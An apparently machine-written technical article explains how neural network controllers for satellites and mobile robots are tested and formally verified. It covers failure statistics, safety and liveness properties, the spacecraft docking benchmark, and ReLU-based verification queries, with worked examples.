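# Verifying neural network controllers for satellites and robots before deployment

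## Why a neural network that steers a satellite or robot needs more than testing

A controller is the part of a satellite or robot that turns measurements into commands. A satellite's controller takes in the craft's orientation and rate of rotation and sets the torque of the reaction wheels, which are spinning masses inside the body that turn the craft when their speed changes. A mobile robot's controller takes in the distances to nearby obstacles and the position of the goal, and sets speed and steering. Engineers have traditionally written controllers as short formulas and tuned the constants by hand. A neural network controller, which machine learning researchers call a policy, replaces the formula with a function that has hundreds to millions of adjustable numbers, called weights, and a training procedure sets their values. Verifying such a controller before deployment means proving,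 for a mathematical model of the machine, that the network never drives it into a collision or some other forbidden state, or finding a case in which it does.

The controller never acts alone. Each command changes the physical state, the sensors measure the changed state, and that measurement becomes the controller's next input. Controller and physical system together form the closed loop. Djebko, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *LeLaR*, describe the loop on InnoCube, a 4.2 kg German satellite that carried the first neural attitude controller to work in orbit. A gyroscope measures the rotation rates, software adds them up into an estimate of the orientation, the network computes three torques, and the reaction wheels apply them. One second later the cycle starts again from wherever the satellite has ended up. If $x_t$ is the state at step $t$, $\pi$ the controller and $f$ the physics, then

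$$x_{t+1} = f(x_t, \pi(x_t)),$$

and a run is the sequence of states that this rule generates from a starting state $x_0$. A poor command therefore does more than waste one step, because every later input depends on it. Djebko and colleagues note that neural networks tend to do well between the cases they trained on and to fail outside them, and a loop can carry the state outside them one small error at a time.

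### How a network learns to steer

Most of these controllers are trained with deep reinforcement learning. The engineer builds a simulator and a reward function that scores what happens in it, but does not specify the right command for each state. A training algorithm then runs the network through many simulated attempts and adjusts its weights so that commands followed by a higher total reward become more likely.

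In *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024) trained controllers this way for two navigation tasks. In Particle World, an agent crosses a flat arena towards a target. Its network receives eight numbers: the distance to the nearest obstacle in each of four directions, and the coordinates of the agent and the target. Two layers of 16 units turn these into four outputs, one per direction. The agent moves in the direction with the largest output, and the size of that output determines how far. The network has fewer than 500 adjustable numbers. The reward is +5 for reaching the target and −1 for a collision, and either event ends the run.

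In Mapless Navigation a robot finds its way through an unknown arena using seven laser distance readings and the relative position of the target, and it sets its forward speed and its turning rate at the same time. Here the reward is +1 for arrival, −1 for a collision, and at every other step

$$R_t = 3\,(d_{t-1} - d_t) - 0.001,$$

where $d_t$ is the distance left to the target. Progress pays, and the small deduction discourages dawdling.

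This kind of training maximizes average reward, which gives rare disasters little weight. A Particle World controller that always reaches the target receives a reward of 5 per run. One that collides in 1% of runs and reaches the target in the rest averages 0.99 × 5 − 0.01 × 1 = 4.94, ignoring the discount that training applies to later rewards. Only that difference of 0.06, amid the random variation between runs, pushes the algorithm to eliminate the collisions. A harsher penalty would widen the gap, but training would still rely on an average over whatever runs the simulator happened to produce.

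Engineers accept this because classical attitude controllers take a long time to design, as Djebko and colleagues point out, and are sensitive to errors in the model and to changing conditions. Training can make a neural network somewhat tolerant of both. The InnoCube team varied the simulated satellite's moments of inertia (its resistance to being turned about each axis) by up to 15% from run to run, so that the network had to find commands that worked across the whole range. But Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, list the known weaknesses of learned robot policies: people cannot easily interpret them, they generalise poorly to unfamiliar settings, and an adversary can craft inputs that make them fail.

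### What a mistake costs

Operators usually cannot bring a damaged satellite back to a workshop, as they can a robot. According to GAO's *In-Space Servicing, Assembly, and Manufacturing* (2025), a report from the audit office of the US Congress, manufacturers do not usually build satellites for servicing, since repairs have required sending people, and robotic servicing remains mostly unproven in space. Operators also cannot watch a satellite continuously and step in whenever something goes wrong. During InnoCube's early tests, they could work with the controller only while the satellite passed over a ground station, for at most about 12 minutes at a time. That is enough for about 720 commands at one per second, while a full orbit lasts about an hour and a half.

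A 2005 collision illustrates the stakes. NASA's DART spacecraft was meant to approach another satellite, MUBLCOM, and manoeuvre around it without human help. Conventional pre-programmed software steered DART, not a neural network. NASA's *Overview of the DART Mishap Investigation Results* recounts how ground staff saw the craft burning far too much fuel but could not intervene because its designers had given it no means of receiving commands. Less than 11 hours into a 24-hour mission, DART hit MUBLCOM at 1.5 metres per second, while its navigation software placed it 130 metres away and retreating. MUBLCOM survived and resumed operation. DART had cost 110 million dollars and fully or partly met 11 of its 27 objectives, but none of the 14 that concerned close-range operations, which were the purpose of the flight.

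### The arithmetic of failure-free tests

The ordinary way to gain confidence in a controller is to run it many times from random starting states and count the failures. Suppose that each run fails with some unknown probability $p$, independently of the others. Then $n$ runs all succeed with probability $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of $p$ at which this probability has fallen to 5%:

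$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

After 100 runs without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is 2.95%. A controller that fails in about 3% of runs would still have about a one in twenty chance of completing all 100 without a failure. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, gives bounds of 13.9% after 20 clean trials and 5.8% after 50. Lowering the bound to one failure in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean runs, and any failure along the way increases the number needed. One failure in 100 runs, for example, raises the bound to about 4.7%.

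These figures hold only if the test runs are independent. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) presents an acceptance test for controllers that a vendor delivers as sealed software. The test keeps runs independent by resetting the simulator each time and drawing a new starting state and new noise. Trials on a physical robot are seldom as independent, because they share a set-up, an operator and often one long session. The bound also covers only the conditions that the tester sampled, so the test computes a separate bound for each combination of sensor noise and actuator noise on a grid, and certifies the controller only where the bound is low enough.

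Even within the sampled conditions, a failure rate is an average over starting states. When both the controller and the simulator are deterministic, each starting state either always leads to a collision or never does. A 1% failure rate then means that 1% of the sampled starting states lead to a collision, and a spacecraft that begins its approach in one of them will collide even though the average rate is low.

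Corsi and colleagues showed that a controller can have a clean test record and still be unsafe. For each of their two tasks, they trained more than 250 networks for 500 episodes with PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. The networks for a task shared one architecture and differed only in the random seed used to set their initial weights. On average, they succeeded in more than 90% of runs. The researchers kept the five best networks for each task, which reached the target about 95% of the time, with those for Particle World ranging from 91.3% to 97.3%. In 100 randomly generated trials, the researchers recorded no collisions.

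They then gave the selected networks to a verifier, a program that takes a network and a range of inputs and either proves that no input in the range leads to a forbidden output or finds an input that does. The rule for Particle World was that the agent must never step further towards an obstacle than the distance to it. The length of a step is the winning output times 0.055, so an output of 0.8 moves the agent 0.044 units, which breaks the rule if an obstacle is 0.04 units away in that direction. The verifier found unsafe inputs for every selected network in both tasks.

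The rule applies to one input at a time, and the verifier can use any combination of readings, including some that no actual run would produce. An unsafe input therefore signals a possible collision but does not establish that a run would lead to one. In a further evaluation, however, the same five Particle World controllers did collide, at rates between 0.21% and 0.62%. If those are shares of runs, the best of the five had an 81% chance of completing 100 trials without a collision, and the worst had a 54% chance. All five rates are also well below 3%, a rate that 100 runs without a collision cannot rule out, so the statistics were sound but the test was too small to reveal the problem.

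To address this, Corsi and colleagues added a shield, separate software that replaces an unsafe command with a safe one, and switched it on only in regions of the input space where they had not established that the network was safe. They used formal proof to establish safety for Particle World, but for Mapless Navigation they relied on a probabilistic estimate to save time.

### Whether more simulation would do

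The collision rates above support the objection that engineers could just run more tests. Simulated runs take little compute, and about 1,400 random ones would have had a 95% chance of showing, without a verifier, that even the best of the five controllers could crash.

Testing provides weaker evidence of safety as failures become rarer. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018), Uesato, Kumar and colleagues at DeepMind tested a simulated humanoid that had learned to stand. After 300,000 training episodes, it fell about once in every 110,000 random episodes. A tester who ran another 300,000 episodes would expect to see two or three falls, but would have roughly a 7% chance of seeing none and declaring the controller safe. The paper also notes that if a carmaker can tolerate one crash in 100 million miles, random testing requires at least 100 million miles of driving.

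Random sampling also puts few tests in the conditions that matter. *Simulation-Based Testing of RCM-Constrained Robotic Software via Task Manifolds* (2026) compares a robot's control software before and after a repair. In 18,412 random simulations of each version, the overall failure rates were almost the same, at 3.33% and 3.39%. Close to the motors' limits, the rates were 6.06% and 4.25%, but only about 4% of the random runs fell in that region, so the difference could still be due to chance.

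Testers can also search for failures directly. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) describes the usual method, called falsification. The tester scores each run by how close it came to failure, for instance by the smallest distance between two vehicles, and an optimiser looks for disturbances that lower the score until a run fails. A humanoid robot's fall gives no such gradual score because it either happens or does not. Uesato and colleagues therefore trained a second network to predict failure from the starting pose, using records of earlier, clumsier versions of the controller. They drew many random poses, ran only the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated the process. This cut the median number of episodes needed to find a fall from 110,000 to 33. On a simulated racing track, the number needed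 to find a crash fell from 1,000 to 5.

Industry has also taken up the idea. In *Bridging Research and Practice in Simulation-based Testing of Industrial Robot Navigation Systems* (2025), all eight participants in a trial rated a search tool called Surrealist effective or very effective at finding failures they had not known about. These ratings are opinions, and the performance figures from the deployment are confidential, but they agree with measured results elsewhere. Targeted search is usually the better use of a simulator for finding and fixing bugs.

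A search that finds no failure is much harder to interpret, because there may be no failure to find or the search may have looked in the wrong place. The predictor that Uesato and colleagues used depends on the final controller failing in ways that resemble its earlier failures, and they acknowledge that the method is insufficient when it does not. Manganaris and colleagues class falsification among the methods that give weaker assurance than proof. Random sampling yields a bound on the failure rate, and a targeted search can yield an estimate if the tester corrects for its skewed choice of cases. Neither can show that the rate is zero, because the starting states form a continuum. Gupta and Hwang (2020) note in *Safety Verification of Model Based Reinforcement Learning Controllers* that sampling a run from every starting state is infeasible.

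Tests still have the large advantage of working on almost anything. Corso and colleagues surveyed them because formal proof scales poorly, and they judged networks with millions or billions of parameters generally too large for it. GS and colleagues used statistical methods because a vendor may refuse to share a network's weights. A proof may be within reach when the network is small, its weights are available and the question is narrow enough. InnoCube meets the first two conditions. Its attitude control hardware is a 40 MHz microcontroller with 256 kB of memory, so a network that fits on it is small by any current standard, and the team that trained the network has its weights.

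### Bounded verification

Bounded verification supplies the narrower question. The engineer fixes a set of starting states $X_0$, a model $f$ of the physical system, and a horizon $N$, the number of control steps over which behaviour counts. If $U$ is the set of unsafe states, the task is to prove or refute that

$$x_t \notin U \quad \text{for every } x_0 \in X_0 \text{ and every } t = 0, 1, \dots, N.$$

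Gupta and Hwang pose the problem for learned controllers in this form, but with continuous time instead of steps. A proof covers infinitely many runs at once because the method reasons about whole sets of states rather than individual ones. A refutation is a counterexample, a specific starting state or run that violates the property and that the engineer can replay in the simulator. The proof's value depends on the three things the engineer fixed.

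A spacecraft benchmark illustrates these limits. *Verifying safety of an autonomous spacecraft rendezvous mission* (Chan and Mitra, 2017) cited the DART collision as a reason for more rigorous checks and verified a simulated approach to a satellite. The controller was a conventional linear formula, but the same limits would apply to a network. The proof assumed that the craft started with no relative velocity, within 25 metres along each axis of a point 900 metres from the target along one axis and 400 metres along the other. It does not cover a craft that starts 930 metres away along the first axis or is already drifting at one centimetre per second. It also covers only four hours, so it does not rule out a collision one minute later.

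In the model, both craft moved in a single orbital plane, the target followed a perfectly circular orbit and the approaching craft had a fixed mass of 500 kg. No real mission meets these assumptions exactly. Gupta and Hwang allow for part of the mismatch by adding an error term to the model and requiring safety for every value of that term within a bounded range. They estimate the range from recorded data, so the proof applies to the real machine only while its deviation from the model stays within that range.

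## Turning feared failures into properties that can be checked

Bounded verification requires the engineer to specify $U$, the set of unsafe states. A verifier works with inequalities between numbers, so to express "the satellite must not crash", the engineer has to decide which distances and speeds count as a crash, and whether the rule applies only at the control steps or also at every moment between them. These decisions define a property, which is a statement that is true or false of each run. A controller satisfies a property if the property is true of every run from the starting states.

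### Safety, liveness and deadlines

A safety property is a statement that something bad, such as a collision, never happens, while a liveness property is a statement that something good, such as docking, eventually happens. In *Defining Liveness*, Alpern and Schneider (1985) distinguished the two by how they can be refuted. A run that breaks a safety property does so at an identifiable step, and nothing later can undo the violation, so a recording that ends at the collision is a complete counterexample. No finite recording can refute a liveness property, because a spacecraft that has not docked by the end of the recording might still dock later.

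Alpern and Schneider also proved that every property can be expressed as a safety property and a liveness property joined by "and". A safety proof uses a condition that holds at the start and that every step preserves, while a liveness proof uses a quantity that keeps falling as the run proceeds but cannot fall forever.

Docking needs both halves. Mandal, Newell and colleagues (2024), in *Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers*, pose it as a reach-avoid property. If $G$ is the set of goal states, then for every starting state in $X_0$

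$$x_t \in G \ \text{ for some } t \ge 0, \qquad x_t \notin U \ \text{ for every } t \ge 0.$$

Bounded verification cannot settle the first condition as it stands, because it follows each run only up to the horizon $N$. The remedy is a deadline. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, require arrival at some step within the horizon:

$$x_t \in G \ \text{ for some } t \le N, \qquad x_t \notin U_t \ \text{ for every } t \le N.$$

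Replacing "eventually docks" with "docks within $N$ steps" turns a liveness property into a safety property, because a run of $N$ steps without docking now refutes it. Different runs may dock at different times within that limit. SReachTools' *Spacecraft rendezvous problem*, a worked example from a software toolbox, is stricter and fixes the arrival time in advance. The subscript on $U_t$ allows the unsafe region to change from step to step, as it must when an obstacle moves.

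Engineers already score simulations this way. In *Neural Backward Reach-Avoid Tubes with MPC Supervision for High-Dimensional Systems* (2026), every simulated approach ends in docking, a collision or a timeout. The time limit is 90 seconds in a model with six state variables and 120 seconds in one with thirteen.

A proof that the craft docks within $N$ steps also proves that it eventually docks, but failing to dock within $N$ steps does not mean that it never will. In *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates*, Mandal, Amir and colleagues (2024) ran networks of several sizes through 4,000 simulated dockings each, starting at rest within 10 metres of the target along each axis. Five of the networks docked every time, the fastest in 50 steps on average and the slowest in 389. A requirement to dock within 100 steps would reject the slowest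 network, even though it docked in every simulation.

### Seven failures and their formal shape

The table lists the failures that engineers most often fear in satellites and mobile robots. A decision here means one evaluation of the network.

| Failure | Requirement | Decisions needed to show it |
|---|---|---|
| Collision | distance $d_t > 0$ at all times | One at close range, otherwise many |
| Excess speed near the target | $\lVert v_t \rVert \le a + b\,\lVert p_t \rVert$ | One if the craft is already near the limit, otherwise many |
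| Excess rotation rate | $\lvert \omega_{t} \rvert \le \omega_{\max}$ about each axis | Usually many |
| Actuator limit exceeded | $\lvert u_{t} \rvert \le u_{\max}$ for each actuator | One |
| Never arriving | $x_t \in G$ for some $t \le N$ | All $N$ |
| Endless loop | no state outside $G$ recurs | As many as the loop has steps |
| Command changed by sensor error | if $\lVert \hat{x} - x \rVert \le \varepsilon$ then $\lVert \pi(\hat{x}) - \pi(x) \rVert \le \delta$ | One, compared on two inputs |

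*Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems* (Amir, Corsi et al., 2022) tests whether networks trained to steer the TurtleBot 3, a small research robot, could drive it into an obstacle. Each network takes readings from seven laser sensors spaced 30 degrees apart and chooses between moving forward, turning left and turning right. The robot turns on the spot, so only moving forward can cause a collision, and the property needs to cover only a single decision. If one sensor detects an obstacle closer than the next step, and the others show room to turn, the network must not choose forward. Without the condition about room to turn, the verifier could count a failure in a position with no way out. The paper has three versions of the property, for an obstacle straight ahead, slightly to the left and slightly to the right. Of 780 networks, all with success rates of at least 96% in training,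 752 violated at least one version.

For a vehicle with momentum, the decision that makes a collision unavoidable can come long before the impact. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) uses a model of one car following another, in which the controller acts every 0.1 seconds and full braking changes the relative speed by 100 m/s² (far more than a real car can manage). Suppose the gap is 0.1 metres and the cars are closing at 5 m/s. The state is safe because the cars have not collided, but full braking needs $5^2/(2 \times 100) = 0.125$ metres, so no command can now prevent the collision. A check of this decision alone would find nothing to correct, because the mistake was made earlier.

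A crash can happen between control steps. With the same numbers, the gap after 0.1 seconds of full braking is $0.1 - 5 \times 0.1 + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 100 \times 0.1^2 = 0.1$ metres, the same as at the start, but halfway through it was −0.025 metres. Checking the gap only at the control steps would give 10 centimetres both times and miss the crash, so Kresse and colleagues require a positive gap at all times.

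**Excess speed and rotation.** A speed limit that tightens as the craft nears its target makes a collision less violent and leaves more time to react to a fault, as *Run Time Assured Reinforcement Learning for Six Degree-of-Freedom Spacecraft Inspection* (2024) explains. That paper also requires the inspecting craft to stay within 800 metres of its target, which is another safety property. A limit on the rotation rate is simpler because it is constant; on InnoCube it was 20 degrees per second. Reaction wheels build up rotation gradually, so a violation usually takes many poor commands. Docking can add the requirement that the joined craft not tumble after contact, as in *Current state of the multi-agent multi-view experimental and digital twin rendezvous (MMEDR-Autonomous)* (2026). A property that ends at docking does not cover this.

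**Actuator limits.** Whether the network commands more thrust than a thruster can deliver can be checked one decision at a time. Designers often clip the command to keep it within the limit, as in the docking task below, which restricts each thrust component to between −1 and +1 newton. Clipping guarantees that the requirement holds, but if the network commands 3 newtons of braking, the craft gets only 1 and comes in too fast. The model therefore has to include the clipping, or the proof will rely on thrust that the craft does not have.

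**Never arriving, and endless loops.** The TurtleBot has no map of its surroundings, so Amir and colleagues could not write "reaches the target" as a formula over positions in a known arena. Instead, they checked for loops in which the robot turns without ever moving forward. Each turn is 30°, so the robot returns to its original heading after two decisions if it alternates left and right, or after 360/30 = 12 if it keeps turning the same way. Because the networks are deterministic, once the sensor readings and the target's position repeat, everything after them repeats too, so a finite run is enough to show that the robot would loop forever.

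A query over several decisions must also link each input to the next, since an obstacle cannot vanish between two readings. Amir and colleagues made the robot's turning angle equal to the spacing of its sensors, so after a right turn, six of the seven readings shift by one sensor and only one is new. With this constraint, the verifier found an alternating loop in 619 of the 780 networks. Such loops are easy to miss in tests. In one example, an extra obstacle 30 degrees to the robot's left changed the input enough for the robot to escape the loop and reach the target. The property still does not guarantee that the robot reaches its target, because a robot that drives round a pillar forever would satisfy it.

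**Sensor error.** The last requirement compares the command for the true state $x$ with the command for a slightly wrong measurement $\hat{x}$. If the network chooses from a short list of commands, the natural requirement is that both commands be the same. No network that uses more than one command within a connected range of inputs can meet this everywhere in that range, because a small error near the boundary between two commands can change the choice. The engineer therefore has to restrict the property to situations where the right command is clear, such as when an obstacle is close ahead. Even there, a network can pass by giving the same wrong command every time, so this check can't replace the collision property.

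### The docking benchmark

Most work on verifying neural controllers for spacecraft uses some version of one docking task, in which an active craft, the deputy, flies to a passive one, the chief. *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* (2025) describes the programme that released this task, along with a three-dimensional version and a satellite with fewer thrusters. Researchers still use the task's equations and constants, as in *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026).

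The state has four variables: the deputy's position $(p_x, p_y)$ and velocity $(v_x, v_y)$ relative to the chief, which sits at the origin. The $x$ axis points away from the Earth and the $y$ axis along the chief's direction of motion. The Clohessy-Wiltshire equations give the acceleration:

$$\dot{v}_x = 2n v_y + 3n^2 p_x + \frac{F_x}{m}, \qquad \dot{v}_y = -2n v_x + \frac{F_y}{m}.$$

Here $F_x$ and $F_y$ are the thrusts, each at most 1 newton in either direction, and $m = 12$ kg is the deputy's mass. The mean motion $n = 0.001027$ rad/s is the rate at which the chief circles the Earth, so one orbit takes about 102 minutes. The network sets new thrusts once a second. The equations assume a circular orbit, a separation much smaller than the distance to the Earth, and too little fuel use to change the mass (Dunlap, Hibbard and colleagues, 2021, *Comparing Run Time Assurance Approaches for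 Safe Spacecraft Docking*).

Full thrust along one axis accelerates the craft by 1/12 = 0.083 m/s². At 100 metres from the chief along the $x$ axis, the term $3n^2p_x$ contributes 0.0003 m/s², so over a few seconds the thrusters have more than 200 times as much effect as the orbital terms. The orbital terms matter over longer periods, since an unpowered craft that starts at rest 100 metres above the chief drifts another 55 metres upwards in ten minutes.

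The goal is a circle of radius 0.5 metres around the chief. The safety property is a speed limit that depends on distance:

$$\sqrt{v_x^2 + v_y^2} \;\le\; 0.2 + 2n\sqrt{p_x^2 + p_y^2}.$$

The limit is 0.405 m/s at 100 metres, 0.210 m/s at 5 metres and 0.201 m/s at the edge of the docking circle. *Investigating the Impact of Choice on Deep Reinforcement Learning for Space Controls* (2024) traces the slope $2n$ to the ellipses on which an unpowered craft can circle the chief. Each ellipse is twice as long as it is wide, and the craft passes the point closest to the chief, at distance $b$, with speed $2nb$. Its speed stays at least 0.2 m/s below the limit all the way around. Dunlap and colleagues treat these ellipses as parking orbits for a craft with a fault, but their speed limit has a slope of $4n$. A deputy moving at 0.5 m/s at 100 metres is within their limit but exceeds the benchmark's,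 so a claim that a controller satisfies the speed limit means little without the constants.

The speed limit also sets a lower bound on any sensible horizon for docking. A craft that always flew straight at the chief at the highest permitted speed would take

$$\frac{1}{2n}\,\ln\frac{0.2 + 2n \times 100}{0.2 + 2n \times 0.5} \approx 341 \text{ seconds}$$

to get from 100 metres to the docking circle. Nobody can prove that a controller obeys the speed limit and docks from there within 300 steps, because no such controller exists. Verification studies often choose a much shorter horizon and drop the docking requirement. JuliaReach's *Spacecraft Docking*, a worked example for a verification tool, covers 40 seconds from starting positions between 70 and 106 metres along each axis. The nearest of these is 99 metres from the chief, so a craft that obeys the limit is still more than 80 metres away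 when the horizon ends.

The starting velocities also determine how hard the task is. The JuliaReach example allows up to 0.14 m/s along each axis, or 0.198 m/s in total, about half the speed limit there. Kresse and colleagues allow 0.28 m/s along each axis, so the total can reach 0.396 m/s where the limit is 0.403 m/s. One second of full thrust in the wrong direction is then enough to exceed the limit.

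### Replacing curves with straight lines

Many network verifiers accept only constraints built from sums of variables with fixed weights, maxima and absolute values. The engineer therefore has to approximate circles and square roots, and each approximation must make the property harder to satisfy, never easier. The approximated goal must lie within the original goal, while the approximated unsafe region and set of starting states must contain the originals. A proof of the stricter property then also holds for the original.

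Mandal, Newell and colleagues replace the circular goal with a square of side 0.7 metres centred on the chief, defined by $\lvert p_x \rvert \le 0.35$ and $\lvert p_y \rvert \le 0.35$. Its corners lie 0.495 metres from the centre, just inside the circle, so every craft that reaches the square has docked by the original definition. A craft may also dock inside the circle without entering the square, but the proof does not count this as docking.

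The speed limit contains two lengths, the speed and the distance. To approximate the length of an arrow $(a, b)$, one can measure its shadow on lines drawn in $K$ evenly spaced directions and take the longest. A shadow is never longer than the arrow, and one of the lines is always within an angle of $\pi/K$ of it. Hence

$$s \;\le\; \sqrt{a^2 + b^2} \;\le\; \frac{s}{\cos(\pi/K)}, \qquad s = \max_i \big(\lvert a \rvert \cos\theta_i + \lvert b \rvert \sin\theta_i\big),$$

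where the angles $\theta_i$ run from 0 to 90 degrees in steps of $360/K$. The strict version of the speed limit uses the upper bound for the speed and the lower bound for the distance, since a shorter distance means a lower limit.

Suppose that $K = 8$ and the deputy is at (3, 4) metres with velocity (0.15, 0.14) m/s. Its true speed of 0.205 m/s is within the 0.210 m/s limit at its distance of 5 metres, but the approximation puts the speed at 0.222 m/s and flags the state as unsafe. This false alarm makes the check less precise but does not undermine a proof. Using the lower bound for speed would undermine one, because a craft flying at 0.215 m/s at an angle of 22.5 degrees to an axis would count as flying at 0.199 m/s and pass. With the 400 directions that Mandal, Newell and colleagues use, the two bounds differ by about 0.003%, so false alarms like the first one become very rare.

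JuliaReach handles the curves differently but also errs toward false alarms. It encloses the possible states in a box and compares the highest speed in the box with the lowest limit in it. Because these extremes may belong to different states, JuliaReach reports only that the property may be violated when the test fails.

### A small approach example

A one-dimensional braking problem is simple enough to check by hand and will serve to illustrate each method. A craft is at distance $d$ from a wall and approaches it at closing speed $v$. At each one-second step the controller chooses a change of speed $u$, and

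$$d' = d - v, \qquad v' = v + u,$$

where the prime marks the value at the next step. The starting distance lies between 3.5 and 5 and the starting speed between 0 and 1. A state is unsafe if $d \le 0$. There are two controllers to compare:

$$\text{A:}\quad u = -\mathrm{ReLU}(v - 0.1d), \qquad\qquad \text{B:}\quad u = -\mathrm{ReLU}(v - 0.5d).$$

ReLU, the standard building block of the networks in this field, returns its input if that is positive and zero otherwise, so each controller is a neural network with a single unit. Controller A brakes whenever the speed exceeds a tenth of the distance, and controller B only when it exceeds half. At $d = 4$ and $v = 0.9$, controller A outputs −0.5 and the next state is $d = 3.1$, $v = 0.4$. Controller B outputs 0, and the craft continues at 0.9. Because $d' = d - v$ uses the old speed, braking reduces the distance covered only from the following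 step onwards.

If controller A starts at $v = 0$, then $0 - 0.1d$ is negative and ReLU returns 0. The speed and distance stay the same, so every later step repeats this calculation. The craft never touches the wall, so the run is safe for any horizon, but it also never gets any closer. Controller B does the same, since neither controller can increase the speed.

Requiring the craft to come within a distance of 1 by step 20 would expose this. The start $d = 5$, $v = 0$ is a counterexample. So is $d = 5$, $v = 0.01$, where the craft does arrive, but only after 400 steps, so the run satisfies the liveness property but misses the deadline.

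Trained networks fail in the same way. The smallest network that Mandal, Amir and colleagues tested had two layers of four units. It obeyed the speed limit in all 4,000 trials but docked within the allowed 2,000 steps in only 10% of them. The next size up docked every time but obeyed the limit in only 11% of trials. A study that checked only one of these properties would have rated one of the networks perfect. Amir and colleagues also found excessive caution in robots, which they measured by how far away an obstacle had to be before the network would move forward. Only two of their 780 networks passed all the collision and loop checks, and one of those needed twice as much clearance as the other.

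### Proofs of the wrong property

It is easy to leave something out of a docking requirement. The goal square restricts the deputy's position but not its speed. Without the speed limit, a craft that hits the chief at 5 m/s would count as having arrived, so a controller that crashes could still be proved to meet the requirement. Kresse and colleagues write that safety requirements are often straightforward to state, which is fair for a single obstacle in a model with exact positions.

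Researchers close this gap in different ways. The benchmark makes excess speed unsafe everywhere. *Investigating the Impact of Choice on Deep Reinforcement Learning for Space Controls* includes speed in the goal, requiring the deputy to come within 10 metres of the chief while moving at less than 0.2 m/s relative to it. In the training environment of *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (2022), moving faster than 0.2 m/s within 20 metres of the chief counts as a crash. The choice affects the verdict on a craft that passes through the docking circle too fast. If the speed condition belongs only to the goal, the craft has not docked yet and may try again, but if excess speed is unsafe, the run has already failed.

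An error in a formula can do as much damage as a missing requirement. The specification printed in the JuliaReach example omits the square roots, so it compares the square of the speed with the square of the distance. At 100 metres, it would allow 4.55 m/s, eleven times the real limit. The program does take the roots, so its result is unaffected, but a program written from the printed formula could have proved the wrong property without showing an error.

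Some properties are correct as written but weaker than they appear. Mandal, Newell and colleagues proved that from every state in a region around the chief, either the distance or the speed decreases within 12 steps. They point out that this does not prove the craft will dock, because it might start to move towards the chief and then turn away again. They leave ruling this out to future work.

A property can also hold because it applies to no inputs. Most single-decision properties have the form "if the input meets these conditions, the output meets those". Suppose an engineer enters an obstacle's distance in centimetres for a network that works in metres, and the resulting conditions contradict each other. No input meets them, so no input violates the property, and the verifier returns the same answer as for a real proof. Two easy checks catch many such mistakes. The engineer can use the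 verifier to search for an input that meets the conditions. The engineer can also run the same query on a controller that should fail, such as one that always drives forward, and if it passes, the property is wrong.

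## Checking a single decision of the network

Some of the properties above, such as the rule that a robot must not drive forward when an obstacle is close ahead, concern a single evaluation of the network. This rule still covers infinitely many inputs, because each sensor reading can take any value in a range. Verifiers determine whether the network obeys such a rule for all of these inputs. Methods for checking whole runs use the same techniques at every step.

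### The query

Kouvaros, Kyono and colleagues, in *Formal Analysis of Neural Network-based Systems in the Aircraft Domain*, define the problem for two networks that Boeing developed. The engineer chooses a set of inputs $X$ and a set of acceptable outputs $Y$, and the property holds if $f(x) \in Y$ for every $x \in X$, where $f$ is the network. A verifier looks for an exception:

$$x \in X \quad \text{and} \quad f(x) \notin Y.$$

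If some input meets both conditions, the query is satisfiable and that input is a counterexample, so the property is false. If no input does, the query is unsatisfiable and the property is proved.

The second condition is the negation of the requirement. The TurtleBot networks give a score to each of three moves, and the robot makes the move with the highest score. If the requirement is "do not drive forward", a counterexample is an input for which the forward score is at least as high as both of the others. If the requirement is "turn left", a counterexample is an input for which either of the other two scores is at least as high as the left score. The verifier checks both cases, and the property holds only if neither has a solution.

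A query can also include one step of the physics. In the approach example, the next speed is $v' = v + u$, so an engineer can check whether controller A can ever produce a next speed above 0.5 when $d$ starts between 3.5 and 5 and $v$ starts between 0 and 1. With a second query, the engineer could check whether the next speed can fall below 0, which would mean the craft had braked so hard that it was backing away from the wall.

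Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network once. An "unsatisfiable" answer comes with no such evidence, so the engineer has to trust the verifier unless it also produces a proof that a separate program can check. The verifier may also return "unknown" if it runs out of time or its method is too coarse. A complete method always settles the query given enough time, while an incomplete one may fail to prove a true property but can still be sound.

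### Two cases for every ReLU

A ReLU is active when its input is positive and inactive when its input is negative. Once the state of every ReLU is fixed, the network reduces to a linear formula, and linear programming answers the query quickly. Controller A has one ReLU, with input $z = v - 0.1d$. When the ReLU is inactive, the controller does not brake, so $v' = v$. When it is active, the controller brakes by $v - 0.1d$, so $v' = 0.1d$.

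A ReLU neuron can be active for some inputs in a range and inactive for others. One such neuron splits the check into two linear problems, and $n$ of them split it into up to $2^n$. A network with 32 ReLU units, the size of those in Particle World, can therefore produce up to 4.3 billion problems. With 300 units, the limit is about $2 \times 10^{90}$.

The input set determines how many neurons are uncertain. In the approach example, the input to controller B's ReLU, $v - 0.5d$, lies between −2.5 and −0.75 over the starting set. This is always negative, so there is only one case to check, and controller B does not brake at the first step from any start.

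No known method avoids the growth in every case. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, argued that deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample is NP-complete. Their argument turns a well-known logic problem, 3-SAT, into a network. A 3-SAT problem is a list of clauses such as "$a$ or $b$ or not $c$", and the question is whether some choice of true and false satisfies them all. With 1 for true and 0 for false, one ReLU evaluates a clause with terms $q_1$, $q_2$ and $q_3$:

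$$y = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - q_1 - q_2 - q_3).$$

For each 3-SAT clause, a ReLU network can compute a value that is 1 if at least one term is true and 0 if none is. The values for $n$ clauses add up to $n$ only if every clause is true. A verifier that was fast on every ReLU network would therefore also solve 3-SAT quickly, and through it every problem whose solutions are easy to check.

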